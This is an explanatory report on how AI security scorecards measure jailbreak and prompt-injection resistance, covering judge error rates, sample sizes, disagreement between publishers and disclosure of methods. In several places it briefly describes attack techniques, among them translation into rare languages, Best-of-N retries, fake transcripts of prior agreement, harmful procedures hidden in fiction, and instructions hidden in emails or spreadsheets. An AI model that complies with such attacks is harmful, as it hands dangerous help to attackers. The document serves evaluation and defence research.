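To see how a judge's mistakes affect a score, let *a* be the true share of attacks that succeed. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it counts as successes. FAR.AI's judge had a TPR of about 76% in the sample that its experts checked. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes.

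Out of 100 attacks, 100 × *a* succeed, and the judge catches a fraction TPR of them. The other 100 × (1 − *a*) fail, and the judge wrongly adds a fraction FPR of those. Dividing the total by 100 gives:

expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can create a gap between two equally vulnerable models. In their example, half of the attacks on each model succeed, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The rates in the middle two rows follow from their figures:

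| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that really succeed | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's TPR | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more of the successful attacks on model A and raises more false alarms about model B. A buyer would see a 14-point gap and choose A. Learning that the judge was equally accurate on both models would not reveal the mistake.

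This also happens with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge measured an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

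If a tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be turned around, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this gives the correct 50% for both models. But the tester has to measure the error rates separately for each model, which means paying people to label replies from each one. If the tester saves money by using the average rates for both (a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%), the corrected figures are 38% and 62%, and the false gap grows from 14 points to 23.

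Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this on biology exam questions rather than safety tests. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but an AI judge scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting the scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points.

Judges can score the same replies very differently. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies, about 45% of which people had labelled harmful. The judges identified between 6% and 97% of the harmful replies. Gao's figures imply that they would have reported attack success rates of about 53%, 36%, 8% and 3%. The three lowest rates came from small general-purpose models whose instructions Gao had not tuned, so a careful tester should be able to do better. But judges from published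 jailbreak benchmarks also vary widely. In *JailMeter* (2026), one identified 26% of successful jailbreaks, while another identified 99%, but 71% of the replies it marked as successful were not.

A test by Nguyen and colleagues shows how a judge can get the score so wrong. They translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the replies back into English. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases gave this attack a success rate of 96.0% across three models, while a language model with detailed criteria gave it 2.7%. When the researchers read the final replies from one of the models, they found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request, without refusing it or helping with it.

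False positives are especially damaging when a tester tries each request many times and counts a single success as enough. If a model never gives a harmful reply but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its replies, then after 100 tries the judge will have recorded a false success for about 87% of requests. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that can try up to 10,000 variations of a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate of the attacks they tested, but the lowest after they corrected for false positives.

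Schwinn and colleagues also checked four judges against more than 6,600 human labels and found them only slightly better than a coin flip on average. That result understates the judges' accuracy across all replies, because people had labelled only those that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. The judges' accuracy also depended on which model had written the reply, which produces the false gap between models A and B.

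### How many prompts are enough?

Even with a perfect judge, two models can get different scores on a small test by luck. For example, Cisco's test at the end of January 2025 of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used only 50 harmful requests. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania picked them at random from the 400 in HarmBench. They ran an automated search for a jailbreak for each request, which cost less than $50 in total, and it succeeded for all 50. People helped to verify the results.

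Fortune (2025) reported that R1 failed every test when the researchers gave it 50 common jailbreak prompts. But Cisco's attack success rate counted requests, not attempts, so a score of 100% does not mean that every attack worked.

The same test gave OpenAI's o1 an ASR of 26% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36%, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. Futurism put Meta's Llama 3.1 at 96%. With 50 requests per model, each of these figures is quite uncertain. A 95% confidence interval, which is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time, runs from 93% to 100% for R1 and from 24% to 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gaps between models are uncertain too:

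| Comparison | Gap in ASR | 95% confidence interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 minus Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64 points | 48 to 76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet minus o1 | 10 points | −8 to 27 |
| DeepSeek R1 minus Llama 3.1 | 4 points | −4 to 13 |

The test clearly separates R1 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It does not show whether o1 was safer than Claude or whether R1 was worse than Llama 3.1, because the intervals for both differences include zero. R1 and Llama 3.1 were two requests apart. If they were equally vulnerable, those two requests would still both count against the same model half the time.

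Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have weakened the model's safety. The test could not establish a cause, and Llama 3.1, which Meta spent much more to train, did about as badly.

Larger tests can detect smaller gaps. The table gives the approximate gap, in percentage points, that two models need before chance becomes an unlikely explanation (at the usual 95% level):

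| Prompts per model | Both ASRs near 50% | Both ASRs near 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 12 |
| 200 | 10 | 6 |
| 500 | 6 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 2 |

A tester needs four times as many prompts to halve the gap. The table also assumes that the prompts are independent, which they often are not.

### What a clean result proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence of safety a test provides when every attack fails. Kaur works for a security firm, APIsec, but readers can easily check the arithmetic. If a model gives a harmful reply to a share p of prompts, the chance that it gives none in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n.

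Kaur applies this to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests:

| True rate of harmful replies | Chance of a clean result with 520 prompts | Prompts needed to keep that chance below about 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |

A clean result is therefore good evidence against common harms but poor evidence against rare ones. If 520 prompts produce no harmful replies, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. That may be good enough for insults, but it is much less comforting for help with biological weapons, because an attacker can try hundreds of times.

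Kaur also asks how strongly a clean result favours a safer model over one that gives harmful replies twice as often. If the two rates are 0.5% and 1%, the safer model is about 14 times as likely to produce a clean result on 520 prompts. Even a single harmful reply would favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate should produce about five. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the safer model is only 1.3 times as likely to produce a clean result, so that result is very weak evidence of which model is safer.

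Comparing two models takes more prompts than estimating an upper limit on one model's rate. A tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts per model, the chance is 23%.

These figures assume independent prompts. But test authors often write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Under a standard correction given by Kaur, 520 prompts in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

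For rare harms, a better attack can be more informative than a longer list of prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team of skilled attackers breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and acceptable ones 10% of the time. If the team fails to break a model, that failure is nine times as likely to come from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. But if the team breaks 85% of acceptable models, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely to come from an acceptable one. To measure how well an attack distinguishes the two, testers have to try it on models already known to be unsafe and on models known to be acceptable. Kaur says that developers almost never report the results of such tests. A whole campaign counts as a single trial, however many messages the attackers send, because they learn from each reply.

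### How large a gap has to be

Security tests still have some value, and Kaur calls it an overcorrection to dismiss them as worthless. Even a poor test can identify a very weak model. A single confirmed jailbreak also proves that a weakness exists, whatever the attack success rate, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of red teaming from their criticism.

The results of Nguyen and colleagues support this reply. Their judges disagreed wildly about which attacks worked best, but not about which models were weakest. Averaging their results over eight attacks gives these ASRs:

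| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Trained classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| Language model with detailed criteria | 10% | 23% | 47% |

All three judges ranked the models in the same order, although their scores for Vicuna ranged from 28% to 87%. The trained classifier's three-point gap between Llama 2 and Qwen3 is too small to mean much by itself. A larger gap can also be unreliable. The ChatGPT judge scored Claude Haiku 28 points higher than Claude Sonnet, but the rule-based judge scored it 16 points lower.

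The judge's accuracy limits how large a false gap between two models can be. If a judge is 80% accurate on a model, its mistakes can move that model's ASR by at most 20 points, even if they all go in the same direction. If it is 80% accurate on both models, its mistakes can create a false gap of at most 40 points, by raising one ASR and lowering the other. The limit is 20 points for a judge that is 90% accurate on both models, and 10 points for one that is 95% accurate.

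A cautious reader can add the margin for chance to the margin for the judge's errors. For two models with ASRs near 50%, 500 prompts each and a judge that is 90% accurate on both, the gap should be more than about 26 points. This is a worst case, and a tester who has measured the judge's errors separately for each model can rely on a much smaller gap. No gap is large enough if the testers allowed one model more tries than the other, because repetition alone can raise an ASR from 1% to 98%.

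By this standard, Cisco was justified in concluding that R1 was much easier to jailbreak than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The lower end of the interval for the gap between the two models was 48 points, so the conclusion would hold even if the judge were only 80% accurate. DeepSeek's safeguards were still weak in a later model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found attack success rates of 98% to 100% against it.

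The insurer from the first section can apply the same reasoning to Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5. PromptArmor's rates for the two models are 23 points apart, a gap that would be hard to attribute to chance if the company ran at least 60 test cases on each model. PromptArmor's automatic verification should also reduce errors from a judge. F5's scores for the two models differ by 0.26 points. If those scores were plain success rates, F5 would need about 74,000 independent attacks on each model to show that the gap was not due to chance.

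## Do different scorecards agree about the same models?

Scorecards mostly agree about which models are very easy to attack. They agree much less about how the more resistant models rank, which is what a buyer with a shortlist cares about.

Agreement is hard to measure because publishers seldom score the same models. These seven have scores from at least two publishers:

| Model | F5 CASI (higher is better) | PromptArmor ASR, November 2026 (lower is better) | FAR.AI cost of a jailbreak, July 2026 (higher is better) | Cisco combined score, 2026 (higher is better) |
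|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.01 (August) | – | over $14,000 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.05 (November) | 10.0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.21 (November) | – | – | 86.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 33.3% | over $14,000 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 93.31 (November) | 33.3% | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 92.31 (November) | 30.5% | – | – |
| Grok 4.5 | 45.20 (August) | 91.4% | $58 | – |

F5's monthly lists show only ten models, so a model missing from them may have scored low or not been tested. Scores are also hard to compare because the scorecards cover different versions of the same model. FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5, F5's November list has Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, and PromptArmor tested Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort.

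Gray Swan's newest reports cover GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. None of these models is on PromptArmor's list or in F5's November top ten. The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis covers 56 models, so it should eventually be one of the easier scorecards to compare with others.

### Comparing the order of models

A reader can't subtract dollars from percentages, but can compare the order in which two publishers place the same models. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. For each model, take the difference d between its ranks on the two lists. With n models, the correlation is:

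ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

F5 and PromptArmor had three models in common in November. F5 ranked them Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5, Qwen3.8-Max, while PromptArmor ranked them Claude Opus 5, Qwen3.8-Max, Grok 4.7. Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) between the two orders is −0.5. If we add Grok 4.5, using its F5 score from August, ρ rises to 0.4, because both publishers put that model last. Neither number means much, since one extra model changes the sign and two random orders of three models match perfectly one time in six.

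The other pairs of publishers in the table share at most two models, which is too few for a correlation. An older list, Superagent's *Safety Benchmark for AI* as it stood in November 2025, allows a slightly better test because it shared six models with F5's lists for October and November of that year. The two rankings of these models were practically unrelated (ρ is about 0.03, using F5's later score where there were two). GPT-5 came first of the six with Superagent and fourth with F5. But Superagent's scores for the six ranged only from 78 to 83, and a third of each score was for factual accuracy, which F5's security index does not measure.

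F5's own two leaderboards have more models in common. CASI covers common attacks and ARS covers adaptive ones, and F5 Labs' monthly top tens for 2026 give these correlations:

| Month | Models in both top tens | ρ between CASI and ARS |
|---|---|---|
| May | 8 | 0.57 |
| June | 8 | 0.79 |
| July | 7 | 0.96 |
| August | 4 | 0.00 |

Only the June and July figures are clearly better than chance. Comparing only top tens also probably understates agreement, because it leaves out the weak models that both tests would rank near the bottom.

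CASI's own results don't always agree from one month to the next, either. For the seven models in both the May and June top tens, the correlation between the two months' scores was 0.54. GPT-5.4 Mini went from last of the seven to third, although its score fell by four points, because most of the others fell further. The correlation was 0.94 from June to July and again from July to August, with six models in each comparison. Two publishers may therefore disagree partly because they ran their tests in different months.

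### Conclusions that hold and conclusions that reverse

Grok 4.5's weakness is the best-supported conclusion in the table. It was the cheapest to break of the four models FAR.AI tested, F5 ranked it last, and PromptArmor ranked it last of 22. The three publishers used different attacks, including jailbreaks and prompt injections, so a single faulty test can't explain the result.

F5 and PromptArmor also agree that Grok 4.7 is far better than Grok 4.5, but they disagree about whether it has caught up with Claude Opus 5. On PromptArmor's scorecard, the gap between Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 is roughly 15 to 31 points, allowing for the published margins of error.

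GPT-5.6 Sol is a similar case. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, but PromptArmor's attacks succeeded in a third of test cases, which put it level with Grok 4.7. These results are compatible because a model can be very good at refusing to explain nerve agents and still follow an instruction hidden in a spreadsheet.

Google's position changes the most between scorecards. PromptArmor ranks Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon first and second, with attack success rates of 2.4% and 4.3%. F5 Labs' November top ten includes no Gemini model, and FAR.AI broke the older Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. In Gray Swan's tests of misuse for chemical weapons, a single attempt was four times as likely to break Gemini 4 Neon as GPT-6.2 Astra. These are different Gemini models, so some of the change may be real improvement between generations. PromptArmor is also the only one of the four that tests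 just prompt injection, and Google may have worked harder on that than on jailbreaks.

Testers can agree well when they attack the same version of a model in a similar way. In March 2026, F5 gave GPT-5.2 a CASI of 92.58 and Gemini 3 Pro 64.44. In XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, GPT-5.2 gave safe replies 97% of the time under attacks on models that read both images and text, while Gemini 3 Pro fell to about 60% on one of the tests.

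Success rates carry over from one test to another even less well than rankings do. Cohen and Segal (2026), in *ENT-IPI Bench*, tested eight leading models as office agents in 147 adversarial scenarios, and every model failed in most of them. PromptArmor also tested office agents with hidden instructions, but only three of its 22 models had an ASR above 50%. Even the same product can get very different results. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a coding agent that withstood every attack in a commissioned test of prompt injection. An outside researcher then broke it in 60% to 80% of tries, though on a small sample. A buyer who compares one model's rate from one publisher with another model's rate from a second is therefore mostly comparing the tests.

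### The model, or the model with its filters

Much of the disagreement arises because publishers attack different things under the same name. This matters most for comparisons of open-weight and closed models.

Without filters, two hypothetical models, one open and one closed, would each answer 20 out of 100 harmful requests. The closed model's developer runs a filter that catches 15 of those 20.

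| What the tester attacks | ASR, closed model | ASR, open model |
|---|---|---|
| Both models without filters | 20% | 20% |
| The closed model's own service, and the open model without filters | 5% | 20% |
| Both models behind equally good filters | 5% | 5% |

All three rows are correct. The first compares the models' training, the second compares what a criminal could get hold of, and the third compares what two careful companies might deploy.

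Cisco aims for the first row, testing models without added guardrails. Sambamoorthy and colleagues argue that this gives a fair baseline, and it does help a company that plans to add its own guardrails. It is also the only one of these comparisons that shows a developer whether its refusal training works. However, some cloud providers' filters stay on, so a closed model may get protection that an open one doesn't. The method also underrates the product of a developer that relies mainly on filters, because its customers always get the model with those filters.

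Artificial Analysis is in the second row. The case for its approach is strong when the concern is deliberate misuse, because anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the filter. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* adds that a developer cannot patch copies already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on them today will keep working. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

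The case against it is that most people who attack a company's chatbot can't disable the company's filters. If the insurer hosted an open model behind a good filter, a stranger who sent it an email containing malicious instructions would have to get past both the filter and the model. The 20% in the second row is therefore much too pessimistic for the insurer, and a buyer who relied on it might reject an open model that would have been adequate.

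FAR.AI attacks safeguards as deployed, so it tests what an attacker would face when using a developer's service. This doesn't put any open model at a disadvantage, since all four models on its first leaderboard are closed, but it makes it hard to tell whether Grok 4.5 had weak training or weak filters. Snyk adds a hardening prompt, a set of standing instructions to resist attack. This is realistic, because many companies would write one too, but it favours models that follow such instructions well. The models might rank differently for a company with a different prompt or none.

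Ubicloud, a cloud company, tries to keep providers' filters from affecting its scores by leaving out any prompt blocked before it reaches the model and reporting those prompts separately. On standard tests, it found that open models matched the closed ones it used as a baseline. This method can bias the comparison because the remaining prompts may be harder. Suppose that an open and a closed model would each refuse the same 90 of 100 harmful prompts, but a filter on the closed model blocks the 60 most obvious ones. The open model refuses 90 of 100 and scores 90%, while the closed model receives only the other 40, refuses 30 and scores 75%. If the filter instead blocked mainly prompts that the closed model would have answered, the error would favour the closed model.

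These choices help to explain why scorecards differ on open models as a group. According to Whitehead, the new tracker found that open-weight models fared worst as agents. In Gray Swan's November contest, the easiest model to break was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, one of NVIDIA's open models. But another Nemotron model, Nemotron-3 Ultra, was fifth in F5's August ranking with a score of 94.65, ahead of every OpenAI model in the top ten. It is safe to conclude that open models are less secure when the concern is what a determined criminal can do with them, but that conclusion is shaky for models that a company deploys with care.

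Testers sometimes don't know what changed between models. F5 scored Grok 3 at 17.94 and later, in April 2026, scored Grok 4.20 at 89.61. F5 said the cause might be a lasting change in the model or just a rewritten system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions), which xAI could rewrite again.

Developers' own reports can't fill the gaps in the table. VentureBeat compared how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta disclose their prompt injection tests and found that the companies use different data and tools. Anthropic used attacks from Gray Swan and the UK institute, along with an internal browser test in 129 environments. OpenAI used an internal test of its connectors, which link a model to other services.

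### Attempts at a common yardstick

In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran 24 models through the same five tests. They cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers of leading models had used only 12. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers of leading models still rarely reported results on responsible-AI benchmarks.

The most recent attempt comes from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which makes its own open models. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced their guidance in October. The guidance provides a shared taxonomy of risks, ways to test for them, and controls. The taxonomy has five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human–AI interaction and bias.

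On 1 December, NVIDIA followed it with Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for finding a model's weaknesses, reducing them with further training, and testing again. Techkoll's *Nvidia presenterar modellfamiljen Nemotron 4 och en testsvit för modellrisker* (2026) reports that the code is public, and that the security company Alice is contributing seven datasets and Gray Swan a dozen tests. Cisco is supplying models and tools for tasks such as checking code and protecting personal information, according to 凤凰网's *助力AI管控* (2026). The partners come from NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not join at its launch, according to Sweezy's *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026).

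Shared tests can make scorecards agree more, but the agreement is then weaker evidence. The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis uses a version of FORTRESS, a test by the data company Scale AI. If another publisher adopted FORTRESS, any faults in the test's requests would affect both scorecards, and a model that happened to do well on those requests would rise on both.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, has proposed a common rating for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, which scores the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The rating is based on how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker, its scope, and how easy it is to use. This could help developers decide which reports to deal with first, but *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that researchers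 still have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks.

A severity rating describes one jailbreak, though, and a buyer wants to compare models. The rating provides no rule for choosing between a model with one severe jailbreak and a model with ten mild ones. Rating severity also requires information that many scorecards don't collect. For example, FAR.AI's $58 attack on Grok 4.5 would presumably rate high for scope and ease of use, but its capability gain is unknown because nobody checked whether the instructions it produced would work.

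AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, standardises the prompts and the method of judging as well as the categories of harm, and grades each system by comparing it with reference models. Two AILuminate grades from the same version of the test are therefore comparable in a way that scores from F5 and PromptArmor are not. But a single fixed test can't suit every buyer. The insurer, for example, would learn little about poisoned emails from a test of harmful requests.

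Many publishers do no more than label their results with categories from OWASP or from NIST, the US standards agency. Cisco has its own taxonomy, which sorts attacks by objective, technique and subtechnique. Such labels help a security team see which risks a test covers, but not how thoroughly it covers them. Failure First's *The State of Adversarial AI Safety 2026* (2026) compared its own list of 36 attack families with several frameworks and tools, and estimated that automated red-teaming tools covered only 9% to 14% of that list.

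Two scores aren't comparable just because they share a label. OWASP's first category, prompt injection, includes jailbreaks, so it covers both F5's CASI and PromptArmor's test, but Grok 4.7 is near the top of one list and in the lower half of the other. Tests in the same category can differ in how hard the attacks are, how many tries the attacker gets, who judges the replies and which filters are switched on. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives an example of how much requests on one topic can differ. An analyst asks a model to summarise public reports of an accident at a chemical plant, then asks how to cause one, supposedly for a training exercise.

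A shared list of models would help buyers more than a shared list of categories. If every publisher tested the same versions of the same ten models, with the same settings and in the same week, readers could measure how closely any two scorecards agreed. With ten models, a rank correlation above about 0.65 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

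## How much of the method can an outsider check?

Publishers of security scorecards usually disclose enough for an outsider to check some of their arithmetic, but rarely enough to repeat a test. A reader can recompute a score, such as Cisco's 86.3 for GPT-5.4, from the scoring weights and the partial results. If the models' replies are available, a reader can also grade them again and look for the judge's mistakes. To repeat the test, a reader also needs the prompts and the model's exact settings.

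### A checklist, and five scorecards

To reproduce or challenge a score, a reader needs the definitions of the harms, sample prompts, the number of attempts, the judge and its error rate, the model's version and settings, the test date, the weights used to calculate the score, the uncertainty of the result, and a record of changes to the test.

Settings are easy to overlook. Conley and Chang tested Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode on and off. The success rate of multi-turn attacks was 44.83 points lower with it on. A publisher that listed only "Grok 4.1 Fast" could truthfully report either result. The name of a model family is even less specific. In F5's *The authority trap* (2026), the smaller of two Qwen3.5 models has a CASI score of 1.28 and the larger one has 80.

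The table applies the checklist to five scorecards. "Not found" means the item is missing from the publisher's main description of its scorecard. A longer document may contain it, or complete an item marked "partly" disclosed.

| Item | F5 (CASI) | Cisco | FAR.AI | Lakera | RiskRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm definitions | Not found | Disclosed | Disclosed | Partly | Partly |
| Sample prompts | Partly | Not found | Partly | Partly | Not found |
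| Number of attempts | Not found | Disclosed | Disclosed | Not found | Not found |
| Judge and its error rate | Not found | Not found | Disclosed | Not found | Not found |
| Model version and settings | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not found |
| Test date | Disclosed (month) | Partly | Partly | Not found | Not found |
| Weights | Partly | Disclosed | Disclosed | Partly | Disclosed |
| Uncertainty | Not found | Disclosed | Partly | Not found | Partly |
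| Record of changes | Partly | Not found | Partly | Not found | Partly |

FAR.AI discloses the most, including how often its judge missed a successful attack. But it has published only excerpts of its jailbreaks, so outsiders can't run exactly the same test.

A score can be hard to interpret without the number of attempts behind it. On Lakera's scale, 0 means a model resisted every attempt and 100 means it failed every time. Lakera gives the example of a model that scored 50.0 in one category. The 95% confidence interval for that score would be about 24 to 76 if it came from 5 failures in 10 attempts, but 47 to 53 if it came from 500 in 1,000.

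Cisco's figures let a reader go further and estimate the margin of error. In Conley and Chang's test, the average model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks, spread over 97 conversations. For a success rate near 50%, 466 independent attacks would give a margin of about 4.5 percentage points either way. But attacks in the same conversation are probably related, and if each conversation counted as only one independent attack, the margin would be 10 points. Conley and Chang publish their own margins of error and warn that the models' ranking can change when the tests are rerun.

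F5 has published data on the code-sharing site GitHub for what F5 Labs calls independent analysis. The data's description lists five figures for each model: its two security scores, its performance, and the two combined figures. A reader can check how F5 calculated the combined figures, but the description lists no prompts, replies or weights for recalculating a CASI score.

Of the five, only FAR.AI reports its judge's errors in the documents used for the table. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) reports that the testing company Aymara validated its AI judge against human judgements. That is better than no check, but a buyer comparing two models would need the judge's error rates on each.

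### Why publishers keep attacks private

A publisher could answer most of these questions by releasing every prompt and reply, but this would damage the test because developers could train their models on the prompts. Criminals could also use the jailbreaks that work. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that FAR.AI held some attacks back.

Releasing the judge can undermine a test as much as releasing the prompts. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why MLCommons keeps the judge for its AILuminate test private. A developer who had the judge could run it on every reply and block whatever it marked as unsafe. The product would then get a perfect score, even though harmful replies the judge missed would still reach users.

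But secrecy also makes bad tests harder to spot. Chouldechova and colleagues could read the test's requests, so they found that it labeled a request for tips on adult dating apps "harmful". If the test had been private, readers would have seen only that models failed 80% of the time in that category.

### Checking a private test

Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so they don't end up in training data. A publisher that does this can still release samples, which show roughly what it counts as harmful. Samples are much more informative if the publisher draws them at random instead of choosing its best ones. If 5% of the requests in a large private test are faulty, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one faulty request.

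A publisher can also release prompts after retiring them from the test. Outsiders can then check old scores in full, which is a good way to find out whether the publisher is careful, although most buyers will have moved on to newer models by then. To prove that it hasn't changed the prompts since the test, the publisher can post a cryptographic fingerprint of the file (a short code that changes if the file changes) on the day of the test.

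A publisher can also give different groups different amounts of detail, which is known as tiered release. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with attacks from a public prompt injection contest. Their team included people from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes, so several organisations could examine attacks that the public could not. Some of those organisations build models, so they have relevant expertise but also a stake in the results.

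An outside auditor could see everything and publish only an opinion. Firms that publish financial benchmarks already hire auditors to do this. FTSE Russell's *Independent Reasonable Assurance Report* (2025) covers the firm's internal controls for its currency and interest-rate benchmarks, measured against principles from IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators. Expana (2026), which publishes food and farm commodity prices, hired the accounting firm BDO to examine its policies and processes.

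Both audits cover procedures, and a company can follow a sensible procedure and still publish a wrong number. The FTSE Russell opinion covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. An auditor of a jailbreak test would also need to regrade a sample of replies and recalculate some scores. It also matters who chooses the auditor. At Expana, the company's own chief market reporting officers select the audit firm.

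AI testing has at least one partial equivalent. In an earlier Gray Swan contest, which covered 44 harmful behaviours by AI agents, the UK AI Security Institute helped calibrate the automated judge and reviewed all appeals that needed human judgment. This put an outside check on the judging, the part of the test most likely to be wrong, although the institute was also the contest's main sponsor.

Outsiders can try to replicate a scorecard's results without the publisher's help by attacking the same models with their own prompts. For example, researchers tested 26 models with an attack called Adversarial Tales, which hid harmful procedures in cyberpunk stories and asked the models to analyse the plots. The attack worked 35% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% of the time against Qwen3 Max. F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026) cites the result as evidence that CASI measures something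 real, because the most resistant models also led F5's ranking.

That July ranking is weak support for the claim, because F5 added Adversarial Tales to its own test the same month. Older scores are better evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 already ranked first in November 2025, eight months before F5 added the attack, with a score of 95.89 (F5 Labs, 2025).

Results are harder to replicate before a model's release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with a usage cap, so they can't run large tests in time. After release, anyone can pay for access, but Axios also found that the computing costs of good security tests were becoming prohibitive.

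RiskRubric's second version allows some replication by letting several organisations test models under one method. According to Catteddu, they must keep the raw results for audit, state which version of the method they used, and produce scores that stay within "reasonable bounds" when they retest the same target. Catteddu doesn't define those bounds. Having several testers should expose a faulty tool, because its scores will differ from the others', but it won't expose a mistake in the shared method, which all of them would repeat.

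The easiest remedy is to let readers report errors and to record the corrections. Gray Swan's tracker has a page for error reports, a public changelog, and a measurement date for each chart. The changelog entry for 2 December 2026 lists new prompt injection results for an NVIDIA model, a credit to Meta on another benchmark, and changes to charts. Arena, which ranks models by ability, has gone further and released the entire history of its leaderboards, which covers almost three years. With such a record, an outsider doesn't have to save the page every month to see when a publisher revised a score.

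A publisher can also commit to its method before testing starts. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) is a plan for testing AI security products that covers scoring, funding, the distribution of test data and the handling of disputes. A vendor that disputes its result can then cite rules that were set before anyone knew the results.

### When the test changes every month

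F5 adds new prompts to its attack library every month and regularly adds new kinds of attack. In November 2025 it added one that asks a model for a deliberately wrong explanation, which often turns out to be correct. In February 2026 it added another that shows the model a fake transcript in which the model has already agreed to help (F5 Labs, 2026). These additions keep the test relevant, since a model that resists only last year's attacks isn't secure, but they also make scores from different months hard to compare.

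Suppose that a model resists 90% of attacks in May. In June the publisher adds harder attacks, and the model's score falls to 72. If the June version of the model still resists 84% of the May attacks, the drop of 18 points has two parts:

72 − 90 = (84 − 90) + (72 − 84)

The model accounts for 6 points of the drop and the harder test for 12. Without the score of 84, nobody could separate the two effects. The publisher therefore has to run a fixed set of old attacks every month alongside the new ones. It can't run them later, because it needs the June version of the model, which the developer may have changed by then.

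Outsiders can also compare repeated scores for an open-weight model, because its published parameters stay the same. F5's *The authority trap* gives the larger Qwen3.5 model, which is open-weight, a CASI of 80 in one place and 58 in another, apparently from a later run. If the parameters were the same both times, the difference must come from F5's attacks, its judge, chance or the way F5 ran the model.

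Rerunning older models makes scores from the same month comparable, provided every model faces the same attacks. F5 reruns many older models, and only 12 of the 55 models in its July 2026 run were new. But it may not retest every model each month. MiniMax M2 entered the top ten in February after a retest, and F5 had previously tested it in December. A model that keeps its score from an easier test can outrank an identical model that took a harder one.

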